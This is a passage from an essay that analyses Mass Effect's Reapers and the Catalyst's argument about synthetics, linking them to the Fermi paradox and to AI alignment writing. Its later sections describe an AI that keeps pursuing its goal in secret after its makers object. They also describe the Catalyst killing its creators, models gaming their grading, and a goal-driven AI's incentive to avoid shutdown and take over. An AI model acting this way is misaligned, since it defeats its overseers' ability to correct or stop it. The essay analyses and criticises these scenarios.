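A filter also has to work nearly every time. In *Don’t fear the Filter*, Alexander (2014) dismisses many popular candidates for this reason. Global warming might kill most civilizations, but it is hard to believe that it kills 999,999,999 out of every billion. Alexander has similar doubts about unfriendly AI, which could be a filter in theory but would have to overtake almost every advanced civilization.

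Like deadly probes, the Reapers would explain the silence with a single cause, which Brin saw as an advantage. But they would have to let almost no one escape. If each of the 20,000 or so harvests caught ten starfaring species (a guess, but in line with what players see of the current cycle), the Reapers have faced about 200,000 civilizations. For even a 50% chance that none escaped, each must have had less than about a 1 in 290,000 chance of escaping.

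Several characters in the games survive a harvest, but most of them are consistent with the theory, because a filter only has to stop anyone from spreading and lasting, and people in hiding do neither. A few Leviathans lived through the first harvest and are still hiding in the third game, deep in the ocean of a remote planet. They have had a billion years to rebuild and haven't dared. The twelve Prothean scientists on Ilos were too few to restart their species, and Javik, a Prothean soldier whom Shepard can wake after 50,000 years in stasis, can't restart it alone. *Beware Future Filters* recommends building refuges against most future disasters but warns that hostile aliens might dig us out of any hole. The Protheans' fate supports this warning, since the refuge on Ilos lasted only because the Reapers didn't know it was there.

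The colony ships in *Mass Effect: Andromeda* (2017) are a much bigger problem. In 2185, a year before the Reapers arrive, a private project sends tens of thousands of sleeping colonists on a voyage of about 600 years to the Andromeda galaxy. There is no relay at the other end, and the Reapers do nothing to stop them. Humans have been using the relays for less than 40 years. The Protheans had thousands of years to try the same thing, and many earlier species presumably did too. If one such voyage had succeeded, its descendants could have come back long ago, with fleets that did not depend on the relays.

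Relying on one method also leaves the Reapers vulnerable to a single failure. The scientists on Ilos altered one signal, and the next harvest was the first to begin without the advantage of surprise. The harvests stop for good in every ending of the third game, although in one ending that takes another cycle.

Alexander also doubts that alien exterminators could be the filter, since a superintelligent civilization should be able to detect and neutralize threats. If the exterminators are superintelligent, they have no reason to wait until their victims have warships. The Reapers wait because they want advanced civilizations to harvest, though waiting exposes them to some risk each time. If the victims are superintelligent, they should notice the exterminators first. In *Mass Effect*, the victims rarely become that advanced, and the relays and the Citadel divert their attention from the threat.

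Even if the Reapers stopped every civilization in the Milky Way from spreading, that would not explain why other galaxies look as natural as ours. Hanson stresses that a filter that leaves one civilization per galaxy is still too weak, because we would then have to ask why nobody has arrived from another galaxy. Ivliev cites a survey that searched for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of a civilization using most of their starlight and found no obvious cases. BioWare never explains why other galaxies show no such signs, and the colonists who reach Andromeda find it inhabited. If every galaxy had its own Reapers, a huge number of separate AIs must all have turned out equally restrained, which is the coincidence that a single Catalyst was supposed to avoid. If something else keeps the other galaxies empty, such as the difficulty of getting from chemistry to complex cells, it could have kept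 the Milky Way empty too, without the Reapers.

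## The Catalyst's case that synthetics always destroy their makers

The Catalyst defends the harvest by predicting that, without intervention, the machines organics build would one day destroy all organic life. The games contain a fair amount of evidence about this claim, much of it unfavourable.

Synthetics were destroying their makers before the Catalyst existed. In *Leviathan*, an August 2012 add-on for *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard dives to the bottom of an alien ocean and hears the history from one of the surviving Leviathans. They once ruled the galaxy and held weaker species in thrall, looking after them and taking tribute in return. Over time, these species built machines that destroyed them. The Leviathan doesn't pretend to have grieved, and explains the loss by saying that "tribute does not flow from a dead race."

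So the Leviathans built a machine of their own, with orders to "preserve life at any cost". Shepard asks why they would do that after watching machines kill so many others. The Leviathan replies that everything in the galaxy had always obeyed its kind, and they thought of the new intelligence as one more tool. The intelligence created an army of servants to gather data on living things, and studied how civilizations develop until it found a solution. Then the servants turned on the Leviathans without warning, and the first Reaper, Harbinger, was made from the Leviathans they killed.

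The Catalyst gives a slightly different account in *Mass Effect 3*. It says its makers wanted it to oversee relations between organics and synthetics and bring peace between them, but every attempt ended in conflict, so it turned to the Reapers. A machine told to keep the peace might act quite differently from one told to preserve life. The games never make clear which order the Leviathans gave, though they probably gave it to keep the tribute coming.

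### The argument in steps

The Catalyst spreads its argument over several answers to Shepard. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Organics build synthetics to improve their own lives.
2. The improvements reach a limit unless organics let the synthetics evolve.
3. Synthetics that evolve will surpass their makers.
4. Conflict between the two is then inevitable.
5. If nobody stops it, the conflict will end in the destruction of all organic life.
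6. Only the harvest can prevent this.
7. The harvest preserves its victims, because the Reapers store them in a new form.

The early steps are the most believable. Organics can try to stay within the limits, and the philosopher Russ Hamer notes in *Mass Effect, Personal Identity, and Genocide* that the galactic government has outlawed AI, mainly out of fear. But a ban has to hold everywhere, and this one doesn't. The quarians built the geth about 300 years before the first game and installed safeguards to keep them from becoming sentient. A single geth program is about as clever as an animal, but programs think better when they share a network. As the quarians relied more on the geth, the network became self-aware.

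The Catalyst says that synthetics surpass their makers "by definition", but that doesn't mean they will destroy them. A pocket calculator surpasses its makers at arithmetic without threatening them, and even a machine that is better at everything might have no reason to fight the people who built it. The Catalyst also has to give a reason to expect conflict, and a reason to expect that conflict to end in extinction.

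### The geth and EDI

The quarians built the geth as cheap labour and soldiers. When a geth asked its owner whether it had a soul, the quarians were frightened that their slaves might be conscious and tried to shut them all down. The geth fought in self-defence. Hamer points out that the quarian military consisted almost entirely of geth, so the quarians lost the war badly. Most of them died, and the survivors have lived on a fleet of salvaged ships ever since. The geth didn't pursue them and left other species alone for centuries.

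The games critic Shamus Young (2016) thinks in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49* that this history ruins the Catalyst's case. He considers the geth possibly the least warlike people in the galaxy and notes that they turned hostile only when the Reapers arrived, so he sees the Reapers as the only apparent cause of the problem they claim to be solving.

This is a little generous to the geth, whose self-defence killed most of a species. The war is reasonable evidence that makers and machines will fight, and the Catalyst's argument doesn't depend on who starts it. But the geth let their surviving makers escape when they could have killed them, which is evidence against the claim that such wars end in the extinction of all organics.

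Only a minority of geth, the "heretics," want to destroy organic life. They accepted Sovereign's offer of a Reaper body that every geth could upload itself to. Hamer finds even their view of organics defensible, since most organics wish the geth didn't exist.

The third game complicates this, because the other geth accept help from the Reapers after all when the quarians attack to retake their home planet. Legion, a geth who has fought alongside Shepard, explains why in a speech that *Mass Effect Retrospective 44* quotes with approval. Geth become less intelligent as their numbers fall, so heavy losses narrowed their thinking until only survival mattered. If the player has Shepard back the quarians, they wipe out the geth, the reverse of what the Catalyst predicts. If Shepard backs the geth, the quarians die instead. With the right decisions earlier in the series, Shepard can persuade both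 sides to stop.

EDI, the AI aboard Shepard's ship, is a more personal counterexample. Cerberus, a human extremist group, built her partly from Reaper technology and restricted her abilities. Superjump's *Superintelligence, Black Seas of Infinity, and Mass Effect* classes her as a friendly AI and partly credits these controls. But the crew removes them in the second game, and Young points out that she still risks her life for her friends. She also falls in love with Joker, the ship's pilot, who needs her help because of his brittle bones. *Posthuman = Postgender?* (2014), an essay on gender in the games, praises the writers for treating the couple with respect.

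### One peace against a billion years

Shepard can't answer the Catalyst by pointing to the peace between the geth and the quarians, and fans on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, ask why.

The Catalyst could reasonably reply that the peace is very recent, that both sides made it while facing a common enemy, and that it is weak evidence about the next thousand years. The Reapers, by contrast, have been at work for about a billion years. Young anticipates a reply of this kind and objects that an ending shouldn't ask players to ignore what the story has shown them. That is a good objection to the writing, but it doesn't make the Catalyst wrong, because a player sees only a few years of one cycle.

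The billion years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because since the first harvest the Reapers have ended every cycle before anyone could find out how it would have turned out. The Catalyst's best evidence therefore comes from the Leviathans' time, when the species that died were ruled by the Leviathans, who controlled their minds. Even then, the machines destroyed only their makers. The Leviathans survived, and new species went on evolving. Nobody in the galaxy has ever seen synthetics destroy all organic life, because no organics would be left if that had happened.

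The argument is stronger if the Catalyst drops the word "always". The last section put the number of starfaring civilizations the Reapers have faced at about 200,000, which was a guess. Suppose each of them, left alone, would have had one chance in 100,000 of building a machine that went on to kill every organic in the galaxy. The chance that at least one would have done it is about 86%. Nearly all synthetics could be as peaceful as EDI, and organic life would still probably have ended. One of Young's readers makes a similar point about the real world: sooner or later, some short-sighted group will build a violent AI and give it the means to mine its own resources. (The same reader wishes the games had shown an AI wiping out a civilization. The Leviathan mentions several, but in a single line.)

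On these figures, though, the Reapers harvest about 100,000 civilizations for each one that would have built the fatal machine. A fleet this powerful could presumably watch for such machines and destroy them when they appeared. It would have to stay awake, and it might respond too late if the machines improved very quickly, but the Catalyst never explains why keeping watch wouldn't work. The claim that only the harvest can save organic life is probably the worst-supported step in the argument.

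The most popular objection is that the Reapers' plan contradicts itself. Another of Young's readers sums it up as stopping people from killing themselves by killing them. This objection mostly fails because the Reapers spare the young species. They sacrifice civilizations advanced enough to endanger organic life in order to protect the rest of it. The gaming blog Ambigaming Corner (2017) defends the plan on these grounds, saying that organics get to flourish before the Reapers take them.

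Digitally Downloaded's *Game theory* goes further and argues that humanity is the villain for fighting back. It compares the harvest to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram from several people onto one. But in the trolley problem we know that the people on the main track will die, while the Catalyst still has to show that synthetics would destroy their makers without the harvest.

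It is also doubtful whether the Reapers preserve anyone. Because they turn only some species into Reapers, many of their victims are simply dead. When Shepard says that people would rather keep their own form, the Catalyst answers that they can't. In an essay on whether Shepard should rewrite the heretic geth to make them peaceful, Hamer argues that forcibly replacing the beliefs at the core of someone's identity amounts to killing them, even if the body survives. The same reasoning applies to the captives inside a Reaper, who have also lost their bodies and now serve the machine that harvested them. The Catalyst could drop the claim about preservation and still say that the harvest protects the young species, but then it would have to admit that it is killing everyone else.

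### Four ways to answer

The argument matters to the player because the trilogy ends with Shepard's response to it. Shepard's allies have built the Crucible, a device that many earlier civilizations worked on but none completed. The Catalyst explains what the device can do, and Shepard chooses what to do with it.

| Ending | What happens | What it implies about the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | The Crucible kills the Reapers and all other synthetics, including the geth and EDI | Organics can do without the harvest and take their chances with future machines |
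| Control | Shepard's body dies, and Shepard's mind takes over the Reapers from the Catalyst | The harvest is unnecessary, though a powerful guardian may not be |
| Synthesis | The Crucible merges organic and synthetic life throughout the galaxy | Conflict is inevitable as long as the two remain separate |
| Refuse | Shepard rejects the offer, and the Reapers finish the harvest | Shepard won't act on the Catalyst's terms, whether or not it is right |

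A player who chooses the Destroy ending because the geth proved the Catalyst wrong also kills the geth. The Catalyst warns that the peace won't last, since the survivors' children will build new synthetics. TV Tropes offers a more hopeful reading, in which organics keep the plans for the Crucible and use it again if synthetics threaten to destroy them. On that reading, the danger is real, but the harvest isn't the only protection against it.

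The Catalyst prefers Synthesis, and choosing that ending concedes the most to its argument. *Posthuman = Postgender?* describes Synthesis as a radical alternative to the old order because it dissolves the opposition between self and other. The Catalyst says that it tried something similar before, that the attempt failed because organics weren't ready, and that nobody can force Synthesis on them. Yet it invites one person to choose Synthesis for everyone in the galaxy. Chris Hepler, one of the game's writers, said in 2021 that the team deliberately gave every option a moral flaw so that none would be right for everyone.

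Many players hated all of this. After the game came out on 6 March 2012, they complained that the ending made their earlier choices irrelevant, left too much unresolved and contradicted the story. A campaign called Retake Mass Effect demanded a better ending and raised $80,000 for a children's charity. One fan complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, an essay in Uncanny Magazine, recounts realising at that point that something was amiss. In June BioWare released a free Extended Cut that lengthened the endings, let the Catalyst explain itself more fully and added the option to refuse. The Leviathan add-on followed two months later. These changes made the argument clearer, but Young thinks no explanation could have helped, because players had spent three games caring about a different question.

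### Rebellion or obedience?

In *AI Alignment Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Tawsif Ahmed reads the trilogy as a story about failing at alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Ahmed borrows an example from a talk by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people tell an AI to make humans smile. The AI starts with harmless methods, then moves on to hormone injections. When its makers object, it continues in secret and eventually fixes everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile. Ahmed argues that an AI told to bring peace could just as easily decide to exterminate whoever was causing the trouble.

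The Leviathan gives conflicting accounts of what happened. It says that the intelligence "betrayed us", but when Shepard calls the machine a mistake, the Leviathan answers, "There was no mistake. It still serves its purpose." A machine that rebels has stopped pursuing the goal its makers gave it, whereas a machine with a badly stated goal may be pursuing it faithfully, and making that machine more obedient would only make things worse.

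Most of the dialogue supports the second diagnosis. The Leviathans said "at any cost" and didn't exempt themselves. If Shepard has met them, the Catalyst denies betraying anyone and says its makers had failed to see that they were part of the problem. It also knew that they objected to becoming a Reaper ("They did not approve"), so it understood their wishes but didn't treat them as a reason to stop. Still, a bad order can't be the whole explanation. The Catalyst must also have acquired a strange idea of what "preserve life" means, since it took the phrase to include mass killing.

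The Catalyst's own history is a problem for its claim that "the created will always rebel against their creators". It is a created being that destroyed its creators, and probably the best example in the series. If it rebelled, Shepard has little reason to trust its advice. If it was only following orders, then the most destructive synthetic in history never rebelled, and the lesson is that creators need to be careful about the instructions they give.

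Superjump compares the Reapers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to collect as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It gives people's survival no weight, though it isn't hostile to them. The Reapers are similarly indifferent to what their victims want. But the AI never stops making paperclips, whereas the Reapers take what they came for and leave the planets to the next species. Yudkowsky's smile machine is a closer match because its goal, like the Catalyst's, was supposed to be good for people.

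Ahmed thought alignment wasn't yet a problem for existing systems, but researchers now worry about it in the systems companies are training. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by this Christiano meant AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and people would be unable to stop them. No one has to give a careless order for this to happen. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days later, Patel (2026) describes the aim as a superintelligence that does what we ask "the way we mean it".

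The Catalyst is a poor model of such a system in at least one important way, because it gives up. An AI that cares only about its goal has a strong reason to avoid being switched off, since it could do little to achieve that goal afterwards. The Catalyst explains its reasoning to a badly wounded enemy who has almost run out of time, and then tells them how to destroy it. It says it doesn't look forward to being replaced but would have to accept it. The game's explanation is that the Crucible has changed the Catalyst, and that Shepard's arrival proves the old solution no longer works. This makes some sense if the Catalyst has always been looking for something better than the harvest, as the Leviathan believes. But it could have said nothing and kept the harvest going while it looked.

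Sovereign's contempt for organics doesn't fit either. Superjump complains that it makes Sovereign sound like an ordinary villain. A machine with no interest in its victims' opinions would have no reason to insult them. Superjump prefers Harbinger's lines in the second game, which can be read as plain predictions. The Catalyst sounds even more indifferent. When Shepard points out that they are in the middle of a war, it replies that the Reapers are no more at war than a fire is with what it burns.
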